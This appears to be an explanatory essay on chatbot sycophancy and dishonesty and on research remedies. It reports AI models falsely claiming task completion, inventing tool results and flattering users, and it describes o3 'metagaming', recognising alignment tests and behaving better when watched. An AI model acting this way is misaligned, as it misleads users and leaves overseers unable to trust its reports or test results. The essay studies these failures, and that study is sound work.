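
| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true that its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256 | 259 |
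| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49 | 35 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |

The highest rate in the table is about one reply in 310, which is rare for any one user but amounts to about 32,000 in every ten million replies. False reports about tools roughly tripled between the two models. OpenAI had judged in the GPT-5.4 system card that a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour was unlikely, especially in the categories that concerned it most. It is debatable whether a tripling from a low base counts as very significant.

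The first row counts a reply only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. It excludes honest mistakes, which the reasoning repeats, so it does not measure hallucination in general. The counted cases are in some ways more troubling, because the model apparently had the relevant knowledge and gave a false answer anyway. The measurement relies on the reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answer. Williams and colleagues think this generally holds for current models but may not for future ones.

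None of these rates shows that a reward was responsible. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, comes closer to explaining one kind of invented answer. OpenAI's testers removed the charts from questions about charts and checked whether the model would still answer. GPT-5.2 did so more readily than earlier models, partly because some questions demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and the model obeyed the format when it should have pointed out that the chart was missing. Such questions don't allow the answer "I don't know", much like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The model may have learned to put the format first because training rewarded it for following instructions to the letter, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

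### Figures that only the developer can check

How dishonest a model appears depends heavily on how its developer counts. The update to the system card puts GPT-5.2's rate of deception at 1.6% of real conversations, significantly lower than GPT-5.1's and slightly lower than GPT-5's. The rates that Williams and colleagues give for similar behaviours in GPT-5.2 add up to less than 1% of replies, even if no reply fell into two categories. Both figures may be correct, since the first comes from a trial before release, the second comes from the weeks after it, and the two use somewhat different categories. Someone who compared figures from the two documents could easily conclude that a model had become more honest when only the counting had changed.

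Williams and colleagues also excluded from their samples business customers, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their 20 categories include emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, but not ordinary sycophancy, so they could not have shown whether the problem of April 2025 had returned in a milder form.

They did make their predictions easier to check by registering them publicly before looking at the results. This helped with a copying error that had made their method look better than it was. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, and they disclosed and corrected the mistake. The accounts of the flattery and the goblins give outsiders nothing similar to check.

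OpenAI's admissions that the failures occurred are easy to believe, because they were embarrassing and many users had seen the behaviour themselves. Its explanations call for more caution, because a company has reason to prefer blaming a particular mistake, which it can promise to correct, over giving the more awkward explanation that its customers like being told they are right.

The choice of cases has a similar bias, even if nobody intends it. The flattery and the goblins came to light because people complained or noticed something odd, but people have little to complain about when a model misleads them pleasantly and in moderation. Failures with a single identifiable cause are also easier to write up than failures with many small causes. Published accounts will therefore tend to overrepresent design artefacts, so the goblin case can't show that most sycophancy has a similarly simple cause.

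All three accounts also come from one company, so they can't show whether developers with different data and rewards meet the same failures. Cheng and colleagues found that models from several companies endorse users far more often than people do, but they had no access to the rewards used to train those models. Combining the two kinds of evidence would require several developers to publish the reward signals they use and how removing each one separately changes their models' sycophancy.

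## Attempts to remove the failures and what remained

Outside researchers can't remove ChatGPT's training rewards one at a time, but they can try remedies on models they control. Each remedy is a small test of whether a failure is a design artefact or has a more general cause. However, a remedy can suppress a failure without affecting its cause. For example, an instruction to disagree more often would reduce agreement regardless of how the model had learned it.

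### Examples that separate truth from opinion

One early remedy trained models only to imitate example answers. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues suspected that Google's instruction-tuned models followed users' opinions because their training examples did not distinguish opinions from instructions. They automatically generated new examples from labelled sentences in public datasets, such as "this movie is great", turning each into a true or false claim about whether the sentence was positive. An invented professor then agreed or disagreed with the claim. The example answer was always correct, regardless of the professor's opinion.

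This works only if the model can already identify whether the claim is true. If it can't, it has no way to find the pattern in the example answers and may learn to answer at random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the claims that each model got wrong when no one had expressed an opinion. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically in a later test.

That test used absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, the models tended to agree with these sums when the user did. Afterward, the larger models rejected them almost every time, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with all of them. On questions of opinion, the models sided with the user 4.7% to 10% less often. The training took between 20 minutes and six hours on Google's chips and did not lower scores on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

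The remedy only partly solved the problem on opinions. Instruction tuning had raised the smallest model's agreement by 26%, and the remedy lowered it by 8.8%. If both figures are percentage points, about two thirds of the increase remained.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) also report in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that agreement fell by about 20% on questions about language research, but the remedy did not carry over to politics or philosophy. The language research questions most resembled the training examples, in which a professor comments on "the field of Linguistics". The models may have learned to discount a professor's opinion in a familiar format rather than learning that opinions don't change facts.

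### Penalising detected agreement

Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward itself. They trained a small detector to read a reward model's internal numbers and give each answer a sycophancy score, then subtracted a multiple of that score:

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

Here *R* is the original reward, *S* the sycophancy score and λ the weight of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ by a rule of thumb, so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward. Shapira and colleagues later derived the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement.

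The researchers trained the detector on about 400 examples. When it was trained only on questions of opinion, it marked down all agreement, so it would have penalised a chatbot for agreeing that the Earth is round. The researchers therefore added examples in which agreeing with a user who was right did not count as sycophantic.

For the main test, a chatbot commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said "I really like the poem" and once after the user said the opposite. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The researchers then compared how often comments became more positive when the user said they liked the poem with how often they did when the user said they disliked it. A larger difference meant the chatbot was echoing the user more.

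They used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mix of human and AI-made preferences, for best-of-N selection with N up to 32. As N grew, the gap widened under the original reward and narrowed under the penalised one. The same chatbot wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference came from the reward. This is good evidence that a reward can increase flattery and that changing it can reverse the effect.

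Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments were still useful, and a poem has no correct review to compare them with. Choosing among 32 answers also leaves little chance of selecting flattery that the detector misses. Long training against the detector would make that much more likely, and the researchers acknowledge that such detectors can be brittle.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

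Damani and colleagues dealt with overconfidence in a similar way, by adding a term to the right-or-wrong reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its confidence as *p*. The table compares this with the average reward for always claiming to be certain.

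| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward only | Added term, honest confidence | Added term, claimed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The average reward for an honest model still rises with its accuracy, so giving a worse answer just to make its forecast easier would not increase its reward. Some other scoring rules would reward this. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would average −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would score 0.

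On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was about the same (62% and 63%). On the six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 for the base model. One variant, which was first trained to imitate 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, had the best calibration on mathematics but became much less accurate on other subjects.

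The two models started from the same base model and trained on the same questions, so the comparison is strong evidence that the design of the reward caused the overconfidence. However, only one of the models practised stating its confidence during training, and that practice alone might explain some of the gain.

The new reward also has limits. With an error of 0.21, the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar questions was still typically about 21 points off. And since *p*² is never negative, the model still gains reward by naming an answer, however doubtful. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it would still give a date, and a user who ignored the low confidence beside it would be misled. The method requires questions with known answers, so it can't teach a chatbot how confident to be in personal advice, such as whether someone should leave their husband.

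### Replacing the human judge

If raters are the source of the bias, replacing them should remove it. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model critiques and revises its own answers using a list of written principles instead of human preferences. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, says this has made Claude less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, and cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence. But Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2 increased during reinforcement learning, which does not suggest that Anthropic had solved the problem. A written principle could still help, much as a request for factual accuracy improved the choices of the reward model they tested.

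Papadatos and Freedman found some evidence that AI-generated preferences are less biased. They repeated their poem test with Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on such preferences. Choosing the best answer from a larger set reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. They suggest that this may be because the preferences lacked direct human bias, or because the reward model was too small to learn to favour flattery. The first explanation is less convincing because the model that produced the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy.

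A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning with Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the chatbot it started from. Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, so a remedy that works with one method may fail with the other.

OLMo 3 is a clearer example of the risk in taking people out of the process. Blank and colleagues traced its sycophancy largely to training pairs that nobody had judged. Taking people out removes their direct influence, but the model being trained can pick up the habits of whichever model replaces them.

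### Training models to report their own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a remedy that leaves the original answer unchanged. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. Training rewards this report only for its honesty, and its content does not affect the reward for the answer, because otherwise the model could get a higher reward by hiding its faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

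Suppose a chatbot recommends five days of antibiotics for a cold because the user seems to expect it. A good report would state that the model had low confidence in this advice. This would help a developer find the problem, but the user would still have the wrong advice unless the product showed her the report. If the model had wrongly learned that antibiotics cure colds, the report would not reveal the error.

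The method also moves the difficulty to another judge, which has to decide whether the report is honest. That is easiest in tests built to provoke a known fault. In ordinary conversations, a judge that misses the mistake in the answer could also accept a report that omits it. The method works only if admitting a fault is easier for the model than covering it up convincingly. OpenAI calls the work an early proof of concept.

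### Removing the habit after training

Some remedies are applied to the finished model and don't change its training. The simplest is an instruction not to defer to the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions drawn from online searches, with a user who believed something false. It reports that the instruction raised the share of correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen by at most 7.2 percentage points.

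When the models could reason before answering, they switched from a correct answer to an uncertain one less often, but they adopted the user's mistake more often if they had been uncertain at first. A model that doesn't know the answer may use the extra reasoning to find support for the only suggestion it has.

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that produce the behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, carried the user's stated opinion to the point where the model chose its answer. Disabling them substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

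But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer. So even if disabling the first group works as a remedy elsewhere, a model may still give in to a challenge that contains no opinion. These results don't show what caused the failure, since training of any kind could have produced both groups of heads.

### When the user is right

If the user with the cold replies that a throat swab found a bacterial infection, the chatbot should reconsider. But a chatbot that has learned to stand firm might just repeat that viruses cause colds.

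In SycEval, the test of rebuttals described earlier, older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave way in 58% of responses, according to a summary by the United Nations University. They moved towards the right answer in 43.5% of responses and away from it in 14.7%. A remedy that simply stopped these models from changing their answers would have blocked about three corrections for every mistake it prevented. The ratio would be lower for models that are wrong less often at first, because they have fewer answers to correct.

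*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models need the ability to adjust their answers to new information, but misuse it when they defer to a user's unsupported claim. Its experiments located a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy, but it warns that reducing sycophancy could make models less responsive to context in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also argues for preserving a model's ability to revise its answers.

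The first of these papers also varied who the model believed would see and judge its response. Models kept using the information in their context even when they were no longer acting as the user's assistant. This counts against the idea that they agree only to please whoever is judging them, though a habit learned from approval could persist when nobody is there to approve.

A good test therefore needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Wei and colleagues trained their models on both kinds but tested them only on false sums, where a model that rejected everything would get full marks. In preliminary tests, the models could not reliably identify true sums even without a user's opinion. PARROT, a test by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, sorts answers into eight types and counts "stubborn error" separately from sycophantic agreement. Developers could use such a count to see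 whether a model had become more accurate or only harder to persuade.

### How current chatbots perform

Chatbots now seem to resist some obvious mistakes well. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT that people use only 10% of their brains. ChatGPT corrected her and stuck to its correction when she insisted and claimed to have researched neuroscience. It also advised her not to quit a secure job to build an app without money, a plan or technical skills. But when she asked it to judge her intelligence from one conversation, it called her "clearly above average" and gave detailed reasons, adding the caveats only later. Five informal tests on one account can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how a chatbot could be firm about facts and still flatter.

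In a larger test, researchers at THWS, a German university, gave several chatbots 192 questions in which people described their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justified it and asked whether they were right. Ariane Stürmer's article *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (БНТ Новини, 2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine out of ten cases. They were more likely to approve in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid a quarrel.

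The nine out of ten in the German test doesn't show that chatbots have improved on the results of Cheng, Lee and colleagues, whose 11 models sided with about half of the Reddit writers at fault. The questions were different, and the models in the German test were already at least a year old. Stürmer also reports that, in Google's own tests, the company's newest Gemini model falls short of the score it considers well balanced. Google has little reason to invent an unfavorable result, but it chose both the test and the target, so the result can't be compared with other companies' results.

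Models that perform well on their own can still be swayed by wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises along with wrong suggestions. In one version, the suggestion came with a faulty justification written by another capable model. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash resisted them best. Some of this may be ordinary persuasion, since a convincing but faulty argument can mislead even someone who isn't trying to please.

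*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that adding a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A model that passes a test without a user profile may therefore agree inappropriately more often in a product that supplies one.

Most of these tests are also much shorter than the conversations that worry people most. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user became increasingly delusional. All eight tended to reinforce the delusions, and they offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. The models are now old, but a test with one question and one reply could not have revealed this problem in any model.

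Making a chatbot stick to facts may also fail to stop it from misleading people by agreeing with them. The Decoder describes work by Chandra and colleagues in which a chatbot limited to true information could still support a false belief by selecting which facts to present. For example, it could tell the owner of a failing restaurant about every famous restaurant that nearly closed in its first year, and never mention the ones that did close. Warning users about flattery also reduced the risk but did not remove it.

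Coirault (2026) reports in *Pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* that de la Loza and Madisetti managed to restrain the sort of sycophancy that makes chatbots call any question excellent. Their study appeared in *ACM AI Letters* in September 2026. Vennemeyer and colleagues were able to reduce praise inside a model without affecting sycophantic agreement, so less praise doesn't prove less false agreement, and the two need separate tests.

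### Passing the check without doing the task

Verifiable rewards replace the human rater with an automatic check, which removes any preference the rater has for agreeable answers. But the check can still measure something other than what the developer wanted. Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as a reward for writing programs. The tests had no bias towards flattery, yet people accepted more faulty programs after the training.

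Training on checks can also make a model reason more about the checking. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning of o3, a reasoning model, before it had any safety training. They found that "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task, became more common during training, both on difficult engineering tasks and in safety tests. In the safety tests, the share of samples in which o3 recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests.

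The rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low during this part of training, and the researchers point out that metagaming, or thinking about the grader, does no harm in itself. The danger is that a model may behave well only when it expects someone to check. Its good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is looking.

Later safety training didn't reliably solve this. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. But in another test, where the model learns that scoring too well on a quiz would stop its release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

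Even in the good result, the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still trying to determine which had happened, and it warned that training directly against metagaming could make a model better at avoiding detection. In that case, a developer who judged the remedy by the model's written reasoning would be like the judge in Lang and colleagues' theory, who rewards a clean record because she can't see what it leaves out.

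Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that learning to exploit rewards led to wider misbehaviour. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no such misbehaviour. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking in the part of training that OpenAI examined.

Verifiable rewards work best when the check covers nearly everything that matters, as it does when a sum is checked against its known answer. Even then, they can leave other faults in place or make them worse, as the late rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions suggests.

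### Is preference training bound to produce sycophancy?

Quan Cheng argues that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on human preferences. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they plan to do, and these factors affect one another, but a rater has to reduce them to a single choice. Because agreement with the user often goes along with quality, the model learns to agree. Collecting more comparisons can't restore the information that those choices leave out.

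Cheng thinks that errors are separate, finite in number and possible to check one by one, so developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer they prefer. Cheng's paper reports no new experiments but cites work in which models trained only by penalizing wrong answers did as well on mathematics as models trained by standard methods.

Blank and colleagues almost eliminated OLMo 3's tendency to give way by swapping the training labels, a result that is hard to reconcile with Cheng's argument. Both versions of the model learned from comparisons, so the comparison format can't have made sycophancy inevitable. The labels were not human judgements, but the argument is about the structure of the signal, so it should apply to them too. Preference training also made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give way.

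Human preferences may also be less biased than Cheng assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that the preference for agreement was concentrated in cases where agreeing was appropriate. It concludes that this weakens the broad explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

The proposed division between preferences and errors also has problems. Only differences in reward matter in the reweighting formula given earlier, so taking a point from wrong answers has the same ideal result as giving a point to right ones. Any advantage of penalties must come from how real training differs from the ideal. And the contractor who missed the mistake about antibiotics would probably miss it again if asked what was wrong with the answer. She might object to the correction instead, because it didn't give a number of days.

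Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic, because they have learned more about what not to say. Wei and colleagues had found the opposite in Google's PaLM models, where agreement rose by 19.8% as the models grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10% as they grew to 540 billion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found only a weak link between a model's reasoning ability and its resistance to wrong suggestions.

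It is more plausible to claim only that collecting more ratings of the same kind will not help if raters prefer agreement and no other part of training corrects for it. Cheng accepts that penalties for errors can't teach everything, and that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may still require positive preferences. Developers would then still rely on what people like when training a chatbot to comment on a poem or comfort someone after an argument, where there is often no clear error to penalise.
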